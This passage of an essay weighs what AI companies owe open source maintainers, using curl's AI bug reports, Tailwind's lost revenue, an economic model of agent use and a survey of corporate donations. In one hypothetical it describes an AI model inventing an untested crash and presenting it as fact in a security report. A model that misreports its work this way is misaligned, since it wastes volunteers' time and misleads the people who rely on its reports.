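His scepticism raises a problem about causation. If other companies' models find nearly the same faults, curl would be hardly better off without Anthropic's. But every company could make this argument, and then none would be responsible for a burden they had all created together. It seems fairer to hold each company responsible for a share, like factories that together make a river undrinkable when the pollution from any one of them would not.

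Does someone who finds a vulnerability also owe a fix? curl's experience with OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open source projects, gives some idea of what a fix would be worth. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an email from 5 November that listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities.

| curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
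| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with advice that would have created a vulnerability | 1 |

Some findings came with patches that were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November. Another 25 findings, all low severity, arrived in early December, and Stenberg said in his weekly email of 5 December that the team would not work on them until after its next release.

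Anthropic probably owes curl nothing for this, because a curl maintainer had asked to join the service and can leave it. Stenberg says the team may reconsider if the findings stay so trivial. If a company sent the same email to a project that had not asked for it, including a patch for each bug would usually leave most of the work to the maintainers. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the fault. At four hours per finding, assessing all 45 would take 180 hours, more than a month of full-time work for one person, and would turn up five minor vulnerabilities.

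A company that sends findings in bulk should therefore assess them itself as far as it can, whereas a student who stumbles on one fault owes only a clear report. The company's staff can apply the project's own severity rules, discard findings that no real user would encounter, and send the rest at a pace the project can manage. The company should include patches that a person has checked. If it still leaves the project with weeks of work, it should pay for that work or lend someone to do it.

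The finder also has to decide when to publish. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days and then publish the details whether or not a fix exists, because companies with paid staff may otherwise do nothing. Volunteers with 45 reports to read may be unable to meet that deadline. curl's experience suggests that most findings can wait. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, and *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the result as "fine". That is the maintainers' own assessment and doesn't show whether attackers took advantage of the pause, but curl has not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023.

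### Help from AI tools

AI tools have also saved maintainers work. Stenberg estimated that by May 2026 they had prompted 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months. Review bots now comment on curl's pull requests alongside human reviewers, and he thinks the project would merge more bugs without the bots. In his weekly email of 21 November, he reported that more than 200 people had code accepted in 2026, a record for curl. Many had help from AI, and some submit fixes for publicly posted bugs.

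The number of people with accepted code is a count, but the number of fixes is an estimate, and the value of the bots is an experienced maintainer's judgement. He infers that AI brought in the newcomers from how their work reads. None of this evidence compares curl with a similar project that did not use the tools. Newcomers also take up time. Stenberg reports that he spends more of his week on reviews, and in October curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests. Other maintainers are divided on AI reviewers. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 48% said they were likely to use AI reviewers as a first filter, but one maintainer interviewed for the study called language models very poor at detecting one another's work.

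If a company's tools save a maintainer more hours than they take up, the company has no net loss to make up for. But the people who benefit are often not the ones who do the extra work. A safer curl mostly benefits its billions of users, including companies that pay nothing towards it, while a handful of maintainers give up more of their evenings. A company also cannot offset the harm done by its own crawler with another company's free review bot.

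### Who pays for one false report

Suppose a student asks a commercial AI model to find a security fault in a small library and write a report on it. The model describes a crash that it never tested. The student posts the report on GitHub without checking it, hoping to be credited with the discovery. Two volunteers each spend three hours establishing that the fault doesn't exist. At $80 an hour, that is $480 of their time.

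The student is most responsible because he chose to send the report, could have run the test himself, and wanted the credit. The AI developer's share of the responsibility depends on what its product did.

| What the product did | AI developer's share |
|---|---|
| Warned that it had not tested the crash, and the student deleted the warning | Little or nothing |
| Presented the invented crash as a tested fact | A substantial part |
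| Wrote and posted the report itself, after the company had advertised it for finding security faults | Most of it |

In the middle case, the student was careless, but the company also sold him a tool that invents evidence, knowing that some customers would believe it. This is closer to the case of the loose hammer head than to that of the man who swings the hammer.

GitHub is partly to blame for what it could have prevented. It designs the form used to submit the report, and no volunteer can build a filter for the whole site. InfoQ reports that in May 2025 GitHub let its Copilot assistant write issues without giving maintainers a way to screen them out. It also quotes Stefan Prodan, who maintains Flux CD, as saying that such platforms have no incentive to stop the many AI contributions, because they look good to shareholders. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*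 (Chiang, 2026) reports that maintainers can now limit who may open pull requests and issues. GitHub therefore bears less of the blame for a report that arrives today than for one that arrived in 2025. If the model was Copilot, though, Microsoft is responsible for both the tool and the platform.

For the middle case, with a report from 2025, a reasonable split might be $240 for the student, $160 for the AI developer and $80 for GitHub. Someone else could defend quite different numbers, but it seems hard to justify charging the AI developer the whole sum merely because the student is unlikely to pay.

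In practice the volunteers would struggle to collect even the $160. Stenberg says that reporters rarely mention which model they used, so a maintainer doesn't know which company to ask. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where a woman whose mother had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy could not find out which manufacturer had made the pills. The court let her claim damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. AI developers could divide the cost of false reports in the same way. But the drug companies had all sold the same drug, whereas some models invent faults much more often than others, so a split by market share would charge careful developers for careless ones' reports.

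## Income that projects lose when AI agents use the software for people

An AI agent can cost a project money even if it never sends a bug report. Many projects give their code away and earn money from the people who visit to learn how to use it. When an agent installs the package and writes the code that calls it, those people stop visiting. The project may then have to support more users than ever with less money.

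### How attention pays

LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, describes how developers usually use open source software. A developer downloads a package, reads the documentation, runs into a problem, asks about it on a public forum and sometimes contributes a fix. The developer learns who the maintainers are, and the maintainers may gain a reputation, consulting work or a buyer for a paid add-on.

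Publishing free software can also bring attention that leads to paid work. In *Someone else's code*, a July 2026 article in the FT Weekend Magazine, Learner recalls publishing a free tool that traced the downstream paths of rivers. It drew more views than all of Learner's later newspaper stories combined, and Learner credits it with leading to the newspaper job. People who teach open source tools depend on attention too. Josh Comeau, who sells web development courses, told Learner that his latest course drew a third as many enrolments as earlier launches.

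Many users and maintainers used to meet on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports 986 new questions there in September 2026, 99.1% below the 2022 level. AI can't account for the whole decline, because monthly questions had already fallen by nearly half from their March 2014 peak of 207,000 when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and others, cited in the paper, found that activity fell more on Stack Overflow than on comparable forums after ChatGPT's release.

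Maintainers have fewer repeated questions to answer, but also fewer chances to become known for answering them. The figures show how quickly people stop asking one another questions once a machine can answer them, but they don't show that people have stopped paying for software.

### Tailwind

Tailwind CSS is a free toolkit for setting the colours, spacing and layout of web pages. Its creator, Adam Wathan, ran Tailwind Labs, which paid for the toolkit's upkeep by selling ready-made page components and templates. Customers paid once for lifetime access, as Wathan confirmed in *Tailwind UI is now Tailwind Plus*. The company therefore needed a steady supply of new customers, and found them among people reading the documentation.

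On 6 January 2026 Tailwind Labs laid off three of its four engineers. PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue* reports that Wathan disclosed this while turning down a volunteer's proposal to publish the documentation in a form easier for AI models to read. Willison (2026) quotes him as writing that visits to the documentation were down about 40% from early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80%, although Tailwind was growing faster than ever. The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* lists the remaining staff as three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee.

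Revenue fell 80% while visits fell 40%, so revenue per visit dropped by about two thirds, unless the two figures have different starting dates. One likely reason is that AI models can now write the kind of components the company sold. The one-time price can't have helped either, because customers never had to pay again. Wathan blames AI, and he knows the business better than any outsider, but his figures combine the loss from people who never saw the paid product with the loss from people who saw it and no longer needed it.

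In September 2026 Shopify, which makes software for online shops, acquired Tailwind Labs. Wathan, who wanted a stable long-term home for the toolkit, writes in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that it was by then getting over 110 million installations a week. Nichols (2026) reports in *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* that Shopify is bringing the team in-house. Shopify already sponsored the toolkit, and Tailwind Labs had quoted a Shopify product director as saying that Shopify relied on it across the company.

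Shopify appears to need the toolkit enough to pay for all of it, much as Google does with JAX. So the project survived the loss of its income, but three people lost their jobs first, and one company now decides how much to spend on it. The maintainers of a package that no single company needs this much can't expect the same rescue.

### A model of the whole system

Tailwind is one company with an unusual product. In January 2026, Koren, Békés and two other economists asked what would happen if the same thing happened to open source in general. Their paper, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, models package writers and users mathematically. Vibe coding means telling an AI agent what you want and letting it choose and assemble the components.

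In the model, a programmer pays to build a package and only then learns how good it is. Most packages turn out mediocre and a few excellent. The programmer then decides whether to publish, which has a fixed cost and brings a reward for each user. The reward can be money, reputation or a job offer. Better packages attract more users, so only packages above a certain quality are worth publishing. Programmers keep building new packages until the expected reward no longer covers the cost.

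Software is also used to build other software. The more good packages there are, the cheaper it is to build the next one, so a gain or a loss anywhere in the system tends to grow.

Agents enter as a second way of using a package. The letter v stands for the share of use that goes through them. If people make 70% of their use through agents, v is 0.7. This has two effects:

- Packages become easier to use. At v = 0.7, the economists' settings make each package about 1.5 times as productive. Existing software counts for a third of what goes into a new package and labour for the rest, so the cost of building one falls by only about 12%.
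- The reward shrinks. The economists assume that someone who uses a package through an agent brings its author nothing, so the average reward per user falls to 1 − v of what it was. At v = 0.7 it falls by 70%.

In the short run only the first effect operates, because programmers take up agents while everyone else still visits the projects. In the long run both do. Putting v = 0.7 into the formulas gives these changes from a world without agents:

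| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per user | unchanged | −70% |
| Packages built | +16% | −74% |
| Packages published | unchanged | −70% |
| Average quality of published packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

The number of published packages doesn't rise, even in the short run. More people build packages, but they compete for the same users, so the bar for publishing rises just enough to cancel the increase.

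With these settings and v = 0.7, the reward can fall by about 11% before fewer people build packages, because it must stay above (1 − v) to the power of 0.1, or about 0.89. This is slightly less than the 12% by which building is cheaper, because a lower reward also means fewer published packages to build with.

Suppose a package has 100 users, each worth $1 to its author when they use it directly. The author needs about $89 to be as well off as before. If only 30 people use the package directly, they bring in $30, and the 70 who use it through agents must supply the other $59. That is about 84 cents each, or 84% of what a direct user contributes. If agent users contribute nothing, about 84% of the author's income has to come from sources that don't depend on usage, such as grants or company contracts.

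Koren and colleagues conclude that open source can't survive widespread AI use if its maintainers earn only from direct users, and they want AI companies to share revenue with the projects their agents use.

### Testing the 84%

One of the model's settings is how readily people swap one package for another. Nobody has measured this for open source, so the economists borrowed an estimate of 1.5 from a study of how the variety of video games affected console sales in the United States between 1994 and 2002. The 84% hardly depends on this estimate, since any value from 1.2 to 2.5 moves the result by less than two percentage points.

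The choice greatly affects how much users lose. At 1.2, which makes packages harder to replace than games, the long-run loss rises from 36% to 49%. At 2.5 it falls to 9%. The economists think packages are probably harder to replace than games, which would make the harm worse. The required contribution of 84% is more sensitive to software's share in building new software. Raising that share from a third to two thirds, which they regard as a plausible upper limit, lowers the contribution to 72%.

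A bigger problem is that the model has a fixed number of users. The dentist who asks an agent for a booking page would never have read a calendar package's documentation. If agents brought a package 70 new users like the dentist, and its 30 existing users kept using it directly, v would be 0.7 and the maintainer would have lost nothing. The number of direct users left is what matters to a maintainer, and v doesn't measure it. Tailwind clearly did lose direct users, but a 40% drop in visits is well short of 70%.

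The economists also hold labour costs constant, although agents now write much of the code. If building a package took a sixth of the labour, the number built would return to roughly its old level, but the number published would still be 70% lower, because in the model that number depends only on the reward per user divided by the fixed cost of publishing.

The assumption to worry about is the cost of publishing, which also has to represent years of upkeep. The claim in the paper's title depends on that upkeep staying expensive. If agents cut the cost of publishing by 70%, the same as the fall in the reward, the number of published packages would return to its level before agents. Average quality would be about a third lower, because fewer people would build packages and more of the mediocre ones would be worth publishing. But packages would also be easier to use, and with the paper's settings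 the two effects cancel out, leaving users as well off as before.

Evidence on whether AI reduces upkeep is mixed. Balter (2026), in *AI made open source fun again*, describes a 15-year-old plugin for WordPress, the website software, that he had almost stopped maintaining. Agents took over the chores, and reviewing their work takes him minutes instead of evenings. This is one person's account of a plugin he already knew well. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), a study of many projects, found no reliable change in how many issues or pull requests projects handled after they adopted AI, and issues took substantially longer to resolve. Projects that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that explain the delay, but the study provides no evidence of a 70% saving.

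The number of new packages has risen since the paper came out. Malo and colleagues report that new packages on PyPI grew by about 1% a year in the two years after ChatGPT's release, and by 23% a year from February 2025, when coding agents arrived. On crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, growth went from 19% to 123%. Growth also sped up among PyPI projects that issued a second release within 90 days, a filter meant to remove throwaway uploads. Published packages don't increase in either column of the table. A lower publishing cost would increase them, so these figures are some evidence against holding that cost fixed.

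Counts of new packages and their early releases are weak evidence of whether the packages will last. A second release within 90 days doesn't show who will fix security faults three years later, and the registries still count packages that their authors have abandoned. Spam and changes in registry policy could also have affected the totals. A maintainer who is losing income may carry on for years before giving up, and a count of new packages would not show that they had stopped.

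Later evidence gives some support to the assumption that agent users bring in no income. Learner reports experiments by Koren's group that were not in the January version. Packages that six coding models often recommended had large increases in downloads, but not in the kind of engagement that usually keeps maintainers going. The paper has since come out as a discussion paper of the Centre for Economic Policy Research, with the same abstract and conclusion.

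### Open source without the business

Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, accepts that the problem is real for firms like Tailwind Labs but rejects the paper's title. He argues that open source is a way for a community to develop software and was never a business model. Tailwind Labs was a business that subsidised an open source project, so its troubles show that one kind of subsidy is failing. He worked for the software company Sentry when he wrote this and is involved in two of the funding schemes he recommends in its place.

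Whitacre cites OpenClaw as evidence that open source is thriving. Peter Steinberger built it largely by vibe coding, and within three months it was the fourteenth most popular project on GitHub. Whitacre also says that agents let skilled programmers make contributions they would never have found time for. But the popularity ranking only counts how many people starred a project, and a three-month record doesn't show whether OpenClaw would survive if its founder lost interest.

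Whitacre's distinction is good, but it doesn't help a project whose engineers the business was paying. If the business fails, they leave, whatever we call the arrangement. Whitacre more or less grants this, since he agrees with the economists that maintainers need new sources of money. He is right about the model's limits. Linux relies mostly on companies that pay their own staff to work on it, and those companies need it just as much when an agent installs it. At the other extreme, Lasse Collin maintained xz for years as an unpaid hobby, so agents could hardly have reduced his income from it. The model fits projects in between, which have enough users to sell something to but no large company that needs them badly.

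How much income a project loses also depends on what it sells. Bleasel (2026) points out in *The value of open source* that open source code was always free to copy, so its value had to come from other things, such as the trust that comes from being able to read it, the community, or a hosted version that saves customers from running it themselves. When an agent sets up a hosted database, the user still pays a monthly bill, but when an agent writes a web page, the user has no reason to buy a template. Some companies have stopped sharing their code anyway. Cal.com, a scheduling service, closed its source code in April 2026, which Bleasel connects with the fear that an agent could quickly rebuild a product as a competitor.

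### Whether lost income is a wrong

In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a man who had opened a rival school in the town, forcing them to cut their fees from 40 pence a quarter to 12. The court awarded them nothing because he had only competed with them. The judges reasoned that a miller has no claim if a new mill nearby takes his trade, but does if a neighbour interferes with the water that drives his wheel.

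Tailwind Labs lost income, and AI probably caused much of the loss, but that isn't enough to justify compensation. The company was never entitled to its visitors in the way that volunteers were entitled to the evening they spent on an invented bug report. People read the documentation because they needed to, and some of them bought something. When they found a quicker way to get a page built, they were free to take it, just as the parents in Gloucester were free to change schools.

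Unlike most new competitors, however, coding agents take away a business's customers while still depending on its product. Tailwind funds its free framework by selling products that developers discover through its documentation, and those sales collapse when agents read the documentation for them. Developers were always free to ignore the paid products, and the agents don't violate Tailwind's licence. But Tailwind can reasonably refuse to make it easier for agents to bypass its sales pages, which is roughly what Wathan did when he turned down the proposal for AI-readable documentation.

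It still seems unfair for the tour company to pay nothing towards the roof, at least once it knows how the museum pays for it. But that unfairness comes from the company's use of the museum, and would be the same if the museum had never had a shop. This is the fair play argument again, and it has the same difficulty, which is that the museum asked for no fee. If the argument succeeds, what the company owes depends on the cost of the roof and the number of visitors it brings, not on lost postcard sales. A project that never earned anything would therefore have as good a claim as Tailwind.

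A company comes closer to wronging a project when it uses the project's own work to draw customers away. An AI model can replace a project's documentation partly because it has learned from documentation. People learn this way too, and someone who reads the Tailwind manual and writes a better one can take half its readers without wronging anyone, provided the words are new. But it would be wrong for a company to copy long passages or get around a site's block on crawlers, or for its model to reproduce one of Tailwind's paid templates, which were never open source. These acts would be wrong even if the project lost no income. Any loss would only help to determine how much the company should pay.

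Agents also make choices their users never see. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) examines 2,430 tool choices by Anthropic's programming agent and emphasizes that the agent installs and sets up the tools it picks instead of just suggesting them. If an agent picks a package because it is popular or suits the job, the projects it passes over have lost in ordinary competition. But if an AI developer secretly took payment for recommendations or secretly favoured its own products, it would be deceiving its customers, and the other projects could fairly complain that they were cheated.

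None of these wrongs is needed to explain what happened to Tailwind or the outcome of the economists' model. Railways ruined many coaching inns without owing the innkeepers anything. A town might still have had good reason to help the inns if travellers needed them and nobody else would provide beds. In the model, users end up worse off as well as authors, so the lost income is not just a transfer from one group to another. That gives someone a reason to pay for the software's upkeep, and AI developers may be well placed to do it. The payments would go to whichever projects people now depend on, including new ones with no lost income to replace, and Tailwind Labs would have no special claim to them.

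## What AI developers give to open source now

AI developers already pay for some open source upkeep, whether or not they owe it. They support projects in six main ways:

- Money for projects goes directly to the people who maintain a particular piece of software.
- Money for foundations goes to non-profits that look after many projects and decide how to spend it.
- Product credits let the recipient use the company's own services up to a stated value.
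- Staff time is work on open source that employees do in paid hours.
- Released code and models are things the company built and then let others use.
- Buying the company behind a project puts its developers on the AI developer's payroll.

Credits and staff time are in-kind support, meaning help that isn't money. Maintainers can't pay rent with credits, which they can use only with the company that issued them.

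### Money for foundations

In March 2026 Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for open source security (Linux Foundation, 2026). Two Linux Foundation groups manage the money. Alpha-Omega pays for security work at projects and foundations, including audits and full-time engineers. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) coordinates security tools and standards across the industry.

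The seven donors belong to five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind. AWS gave $2.5 million, exactly a fifth of the total, so the five groups may have given equal amounts.

Alpha-Omega had already made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, or a little under $300,000 each on average. The 2025 results that AWS lists include fixes for two serious vulnerabilities in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and the FreeBSD operating system's move to a version of OpenSSL that will receive support until 2030. AWS is a donor and chose these examples, but they are specific enough for anyone to check. Alpha-Omega also pays for two security posts at the foundation behind Python, according to Linuxiac's *Python Software Foundation Receives $1.5 Million From Anthropic*.

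The donors want the March money to help maintainers handle the rush of security reports that AI tools produce. Several donors sell those tools, so the grant looks partly like compensation. AWS nearly accepts this when it writes that responsibility "cannot and should not fall entirely on overwhelmed maintainers". But the announcement doesn't indicate that the donors based the sum on the hours maintainers had lost. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, warned in the same announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He put more hope in OpenSSF's ability to help projects sort through the reports.

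Anthropic has also made gifts of its own, including a January 2026 promise of $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI. The money is mainly for security, but some will go towards PyPI's running costs and the developers the foundation employs to work on Python itself. PyPI now acts against malicious packages mostly after somebody reports them. The foundation plans tools that check every package on upload, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*. The gift matches Anthropic's own use of open source unusually well, because its engineers and its customers' agents both install packages from PyPI.

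In April 2026 Anthropic gave another $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The gift started an initiative that aims to raise $10 million and run for at least three years. Alpha-Omega added $250,000. The foundation plans to give its projects access to AI models, support the projects that AI systems rely on, and pay for events. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how it has since used Anthropic's donation to scan its projects for security faults.

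The initiative may give Apache's volunteers, such as Log4j's maintainers, better scans and more findings to deal with, but still no pay. If the foundation buys access to commercial models, some of the money will go back to AI developers.

OpenAI's largest published gift to a single foundation is smaller. In June 2026 it joined the Rust Foundation (2026), which supports the Rust programming language, and said it would contribute $600,000, including the membership fee. The rest supports the language's development and the maintainers of widely used Rust packages. OpenAI also gained a board seat, which it gave to Predrag Gruevski, an employee who maintains a Rust tool. OpenAI has a direct interest in the language because it wrote the command-line version of Codex, its coding agent, in Rust.

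Meta has mostly supported projects that it started. It handed PyTorch to the Linux Foundation in 2022, and AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined the new PyTorch Foundation's board. In October 2025 Meta promised more than $3 million over five years, plus engineers' time, to a new foundation for React, its toolkit for building web pages. Other companies now share the work and the decisions, but Meta still needs both tools for its own products.

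Some of this money is easy to count twice. Anthropic says it gave $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF under Project Glasswing, its security programme. This is probably its share of the March grant, announced three weeks earlier, since one-fifth of that grant is also $2.5 million. If so, Anthropic's cash gifts total $5.5 million, made up of this $2.5 million and the two gifts of $1.5 million each. If the Glasswing money is separate and Anthropic also paid a fifth of the March grant, the total is $8 million.

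### Money for projects

Much less cash goes directly to projects. Google's open source office gave $2 million to more than 40 projects in 2025, according to *Adapting open source practices to an AI-first world* (2026). That is less than $50,000 each on average, which in many countries would not pay one full-time programmer for a year. Google's Summer of Code also supported 1,280 people in contributing to 185 open source organisations that year. The programme pays newcomers, but the maintainers who mentor them do much of the teaching unpaid.

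After the layoffs at Tailwind Labs, Google's AI Studio team became a sponsor of Tailwind CSS. Microsoft and other companies pay for a GitHub fund that gives projects about $10,000 each, along with security training.

AI developers can give a foundation one large payment, whereas paying a thousand maintainers means finding them, agreeing terms and dealing with tax in dozens of countries. Giving through foundations is therefore practical, but it can miss projects such as xz, which belonged to no large foundation when Lasse Collin was maintaining it alone. Alpha-Omega funds individual projects, so it could have helped him, but somebody would have had to notice that he needed it.

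### Credits

Anthropic's largest pledge, made when it launched Glasswing in April 2026, is up to $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had held back. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic added about 150 more in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

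We can't say how much of the $100 million in credits helped open source. The partners could also use the model on their own private software, and a bank that scans its payment system doesn't help open source volunteers. The amount was also "up to" $100 million, so some credits may go unused.

Some of the results were still valuable. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg, a video-processing tool. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The model also found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Maintainers have fixed both.

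Credits have a list price, a cost to the company and a value to the recipient, and these can differ so much that it makes no sense to add credits to cash. Suppose a company gives a volunteer $10,000 in credits. Running the models he uses costs the company $4,000, and he would have been just as happy with $500 in cash, but the company can still announce a gift of $10,000. If the model finds a fault that would have let criminals into thousands of companies, the credits were worth far more than their price, though mostly to those companies.

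In August Anthropic announced another $35 million in credits, which it calls the Defender Advantage Fund. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the credits will go to organisations that help maintainers secure their software, starting with a few large trial grants. The organisations can use them to fix known faults, automate scanning, and redesign projects so that whole classes of attack stop working. The Next Web (2026) argues that the fund "points at the real bottleneck". Models found vulnerabilities faster than people could fix them, so credits for writing fixes are more useful than credits for finding more. But the credits don't pay the people who still have to check each fix.

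Anthropic has run into the same limit. By October 2026 it had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in open source projects, and its staff had checked about 6,000 of them, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). At four hours each, checking the other 23,000 would take 92,000 hours, or a year's work for about 50 people. At $80 an hour, that would cost about $7.4 million, nearly twice the cash Anthropic gave through Glasswing.

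Its answer was OSS Scanner, the free service that sent curl its 45 findings. According to *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026), some projects had asked for everything the model had found, even unchecked. Projects that sign up get their reports sooner, but the reports may be wrong, and the maintainers have to check them. That can be worthwhile for a project with paid security staff, but it may mostly mean extra work for two volunteers, though they can refuse it.

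Edward Yoon makes a broader criticism in *On AI Funding and Open Source Sustainability*. Yoon argues that credits tie maintainers' work to the donor's platform, and that this work tends to be on things the donor wants its models to do better, such as finding and fixing faults. AI use creates extra work for maintainers, the companies offer tools to deal with it, and the results improve the companies' models. Yoon doesn't think this is wrong in itself, but asks how much of the value reaches the people who do the work.

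### Support or marketing

On 27 February 2026 Anthropic offered maintainers of popular projects six months of Claude Max, a subscription that costs $200 a month. A week later OpenAI offered them six months of ChatGPT Pro, which costs the same and included its coding agent. *Codex for Open Source* (Willison, 2026) compares the two offers. Anthropic asked for at least 5,000 stars on GitHub or a million downloads from npm, while OpenAI set no threshold but asked applicants about stars, downloads and why their project mattered.

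Each offer is worth $1,200 at list price. A sceptic would call it a free trial, since it ends about when the maintainer has come to rely on the tool, which then costs $200 a month. Giving the tool to maintainers of well-known projects also advertises it, because other programmers copy the tools those maintainers use. The same suspicion applies to OpenAI's earlier Codex fund, announced in 2025, which offered $1 million in credits, in grants of up to $25,000, to open source projects that used OpenAI's models.

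A defender of these offers can say that maintainers can decide for themselves and cancel, and that the tools do save some of them time. A maintainer with forty reports to read may well prefer a good model to a note of thanks. The offers would help people like Balter, whose agents took over the chores on his old WordPress plugin.

An offer meant only to help maintainers would probably not stop after six months, since their work continues. It would go to those who need help most, and popularity is a poor guide to that. mpmath comes with every standard PyTorch installation but has far fewer than 5,000 stars, and npm's download figures don't cover Python packages. It would also let maintainers choose a competitor's tool, or cash. By these standards the subscriptions are mostly marketing, though they do the recipients some good. That is no reason for a maintainer to refuse one, but the company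 should not present them as its share of the upkeep.

### Staff time, code and models

Google's contribution in staff time may well be worth more than all the cash gifts combined. Google reports that roughly 10% of full-time employees at Alphabet, its parent company, contributed to open source in 2025. Alphabet has about 190,000 employees, so that would be some 19,000 people. The projects with the most Alphabet contributors include some that Google doesn't run, such as vLLM, Rust and LLVM, a set of tools for turning source code into programs.

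But the figure counts people, not the time they worked. If each of the 19,000 gave one day a year, that would equal about 80 full-time jobs; one day a week would equal 3,800. The count also includes work on Google's own projects and employees' personal ones. Alphabet's projects also received code from more than 20,000 outside accounts that year.

AI agents now do some of this work. Google says that CodeMender, an agent that writes security fixes, had 72 fixes accepted by open source projects in its first six months. Accepted fixes are better evidence of help than a count of faults found.

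Microsoft pays engineers to work on Linux and PostgreSQL, including Andres Freund, who found the xz backdoor. GitHub hosts public projects and runs their automated tests for free. For a small project, these services may be the most useful thing any AI developer provides. They also bring GitHub the users and code that make its paid products attractive.

Besides training frameworks and open models, AI developers have given away standards. In 2025 Google gave the Linux Foundation its Agent2Agent protocol, a common format that lets AI agents from different companies communicate. Anthropic did the same that December with its Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other programs. When others adopt a company's standard, both they and the company benefit.

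In June 2026, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a shared project that combines staff time and money. Its 19 founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft with GitHub, and OpenAI, along with banks and telecoms companies. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), several organisations previously worked on the same fault separately and overwhelmed maintainers with duplicate reports. Akrites has one team that gathers findings, works out a fix with the maintainers, and helps critical services install it before attackers can use the fault.

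This is a sensible way to share the burden when several companies' models find the same faults and nobody can tell how much work each company's reports caused. The shortage is also in fixing faults. Endor Labs, a security company and Akrites member, says that maintainers have patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed vulnerabilities found in the months before the launch. Endor Labs sells products for this problem, so there is reason for some caution about the figure.

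Akrites will also act as "maintainer of last resort" for important packages that nobody looks after. That would be safer than what happened at xz, where a stranger volunteered, because the new maintainers would have known employers. It raises the question of who decides that a package has been abandoned, since some good software goes years without needing a change. The members promised engineers and money, but the announcement gives no figure for either. Alpha-Omega supplies the seed funding, so part of Akrites's budget may already be counted in the $12.5 million.

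### Buying the company

In December 2025 Anthropic bought the company behind Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and installs packages. Anthropic's Claude Code is built on Bun, so a fault in Bun can break it. Bun had investors but no revenue, and would eventually have needed something to sell. Anthropic took on the team and promised to keep Bun open source under the MIT licence.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Astral, which makes two popular tools for Python programmers: uv, which installs packages, and Ruff, which checks code for mistakes. Astral's team was to join the Codex team, and OpenAI said it would keep supporting the open source tools. OpenAI did not publish a price.

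A purchase like this removes one danger for users, because the developers have salaries and no longer need to sell anything to the people who read the documentation. Tailwind Labs got into trouble by relying on such sales. But programmers who use Claude Code now also depend on OpenAI for uv. OpenAI decides which features come first, and a promise to keep the software open source does little to limit that choice.

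Both projects have permissive licences, which give users some protection. Nobody can withdraw the versions already published, and unhappy users can start a fork. But a fork needs people who understand the code, and the people who understand it best now work for the buyer.

Counting the purchase price as support for open source would be odd, because the money went to founders, employees and investors in exchange for a business. The buyer's later spending on upkeep can count, to the extent that it benefits people outside the company.

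### The gifts side by side

| Donor and recipient | Form | Amount | Duration | Who decides how to use it | What the donor gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven donors to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | Cash | $12.5 million | Not stated | The two groups | Safer software to build on |
| Anthropic to the Python Software Foundation | Cash | $1.5 million | Two years | The foundation, mainly for security | A safer PyPI |
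| Anthropic to Apache | Cash | $1.5 million | Initiative runs at least three years | The foundation | Safer data tools |
| OpenAI to the Rust Foundation | Cash, including membership | $600,000 | Not stated | The foundation | A board seat |
| Meta to the React Foundation | Cash, plus staff time | Over $3 million | Five years | The foundation | Shared upkeep of its own toolkit |
| Google to over 40 projects | Cash | $2 million | 2025 | Google picks the projects | Upkeep of software it may use |
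| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Credits | Up to $100 million | Trial period of the model | Anthropic picks the recipients | Customers, and experience with its model |
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | Credits | $35 million | Not stated | Anthropic picks the recipients | Much the same |
| Anthropic and OpenAI to maintainers | Subscriptions | $1,200 each at list price | Six months | The companies pick the recipients | Possible subscribers |

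AI developers mostly let others decide how to spend their cash gifts, but in the credit schemes they choose the recipients and supply the service. Nearly all the cash they gave in 2026 is for security, with far less for the ordinary work of answering questions, reviewing changes and keeping a package working with the next version of Python.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

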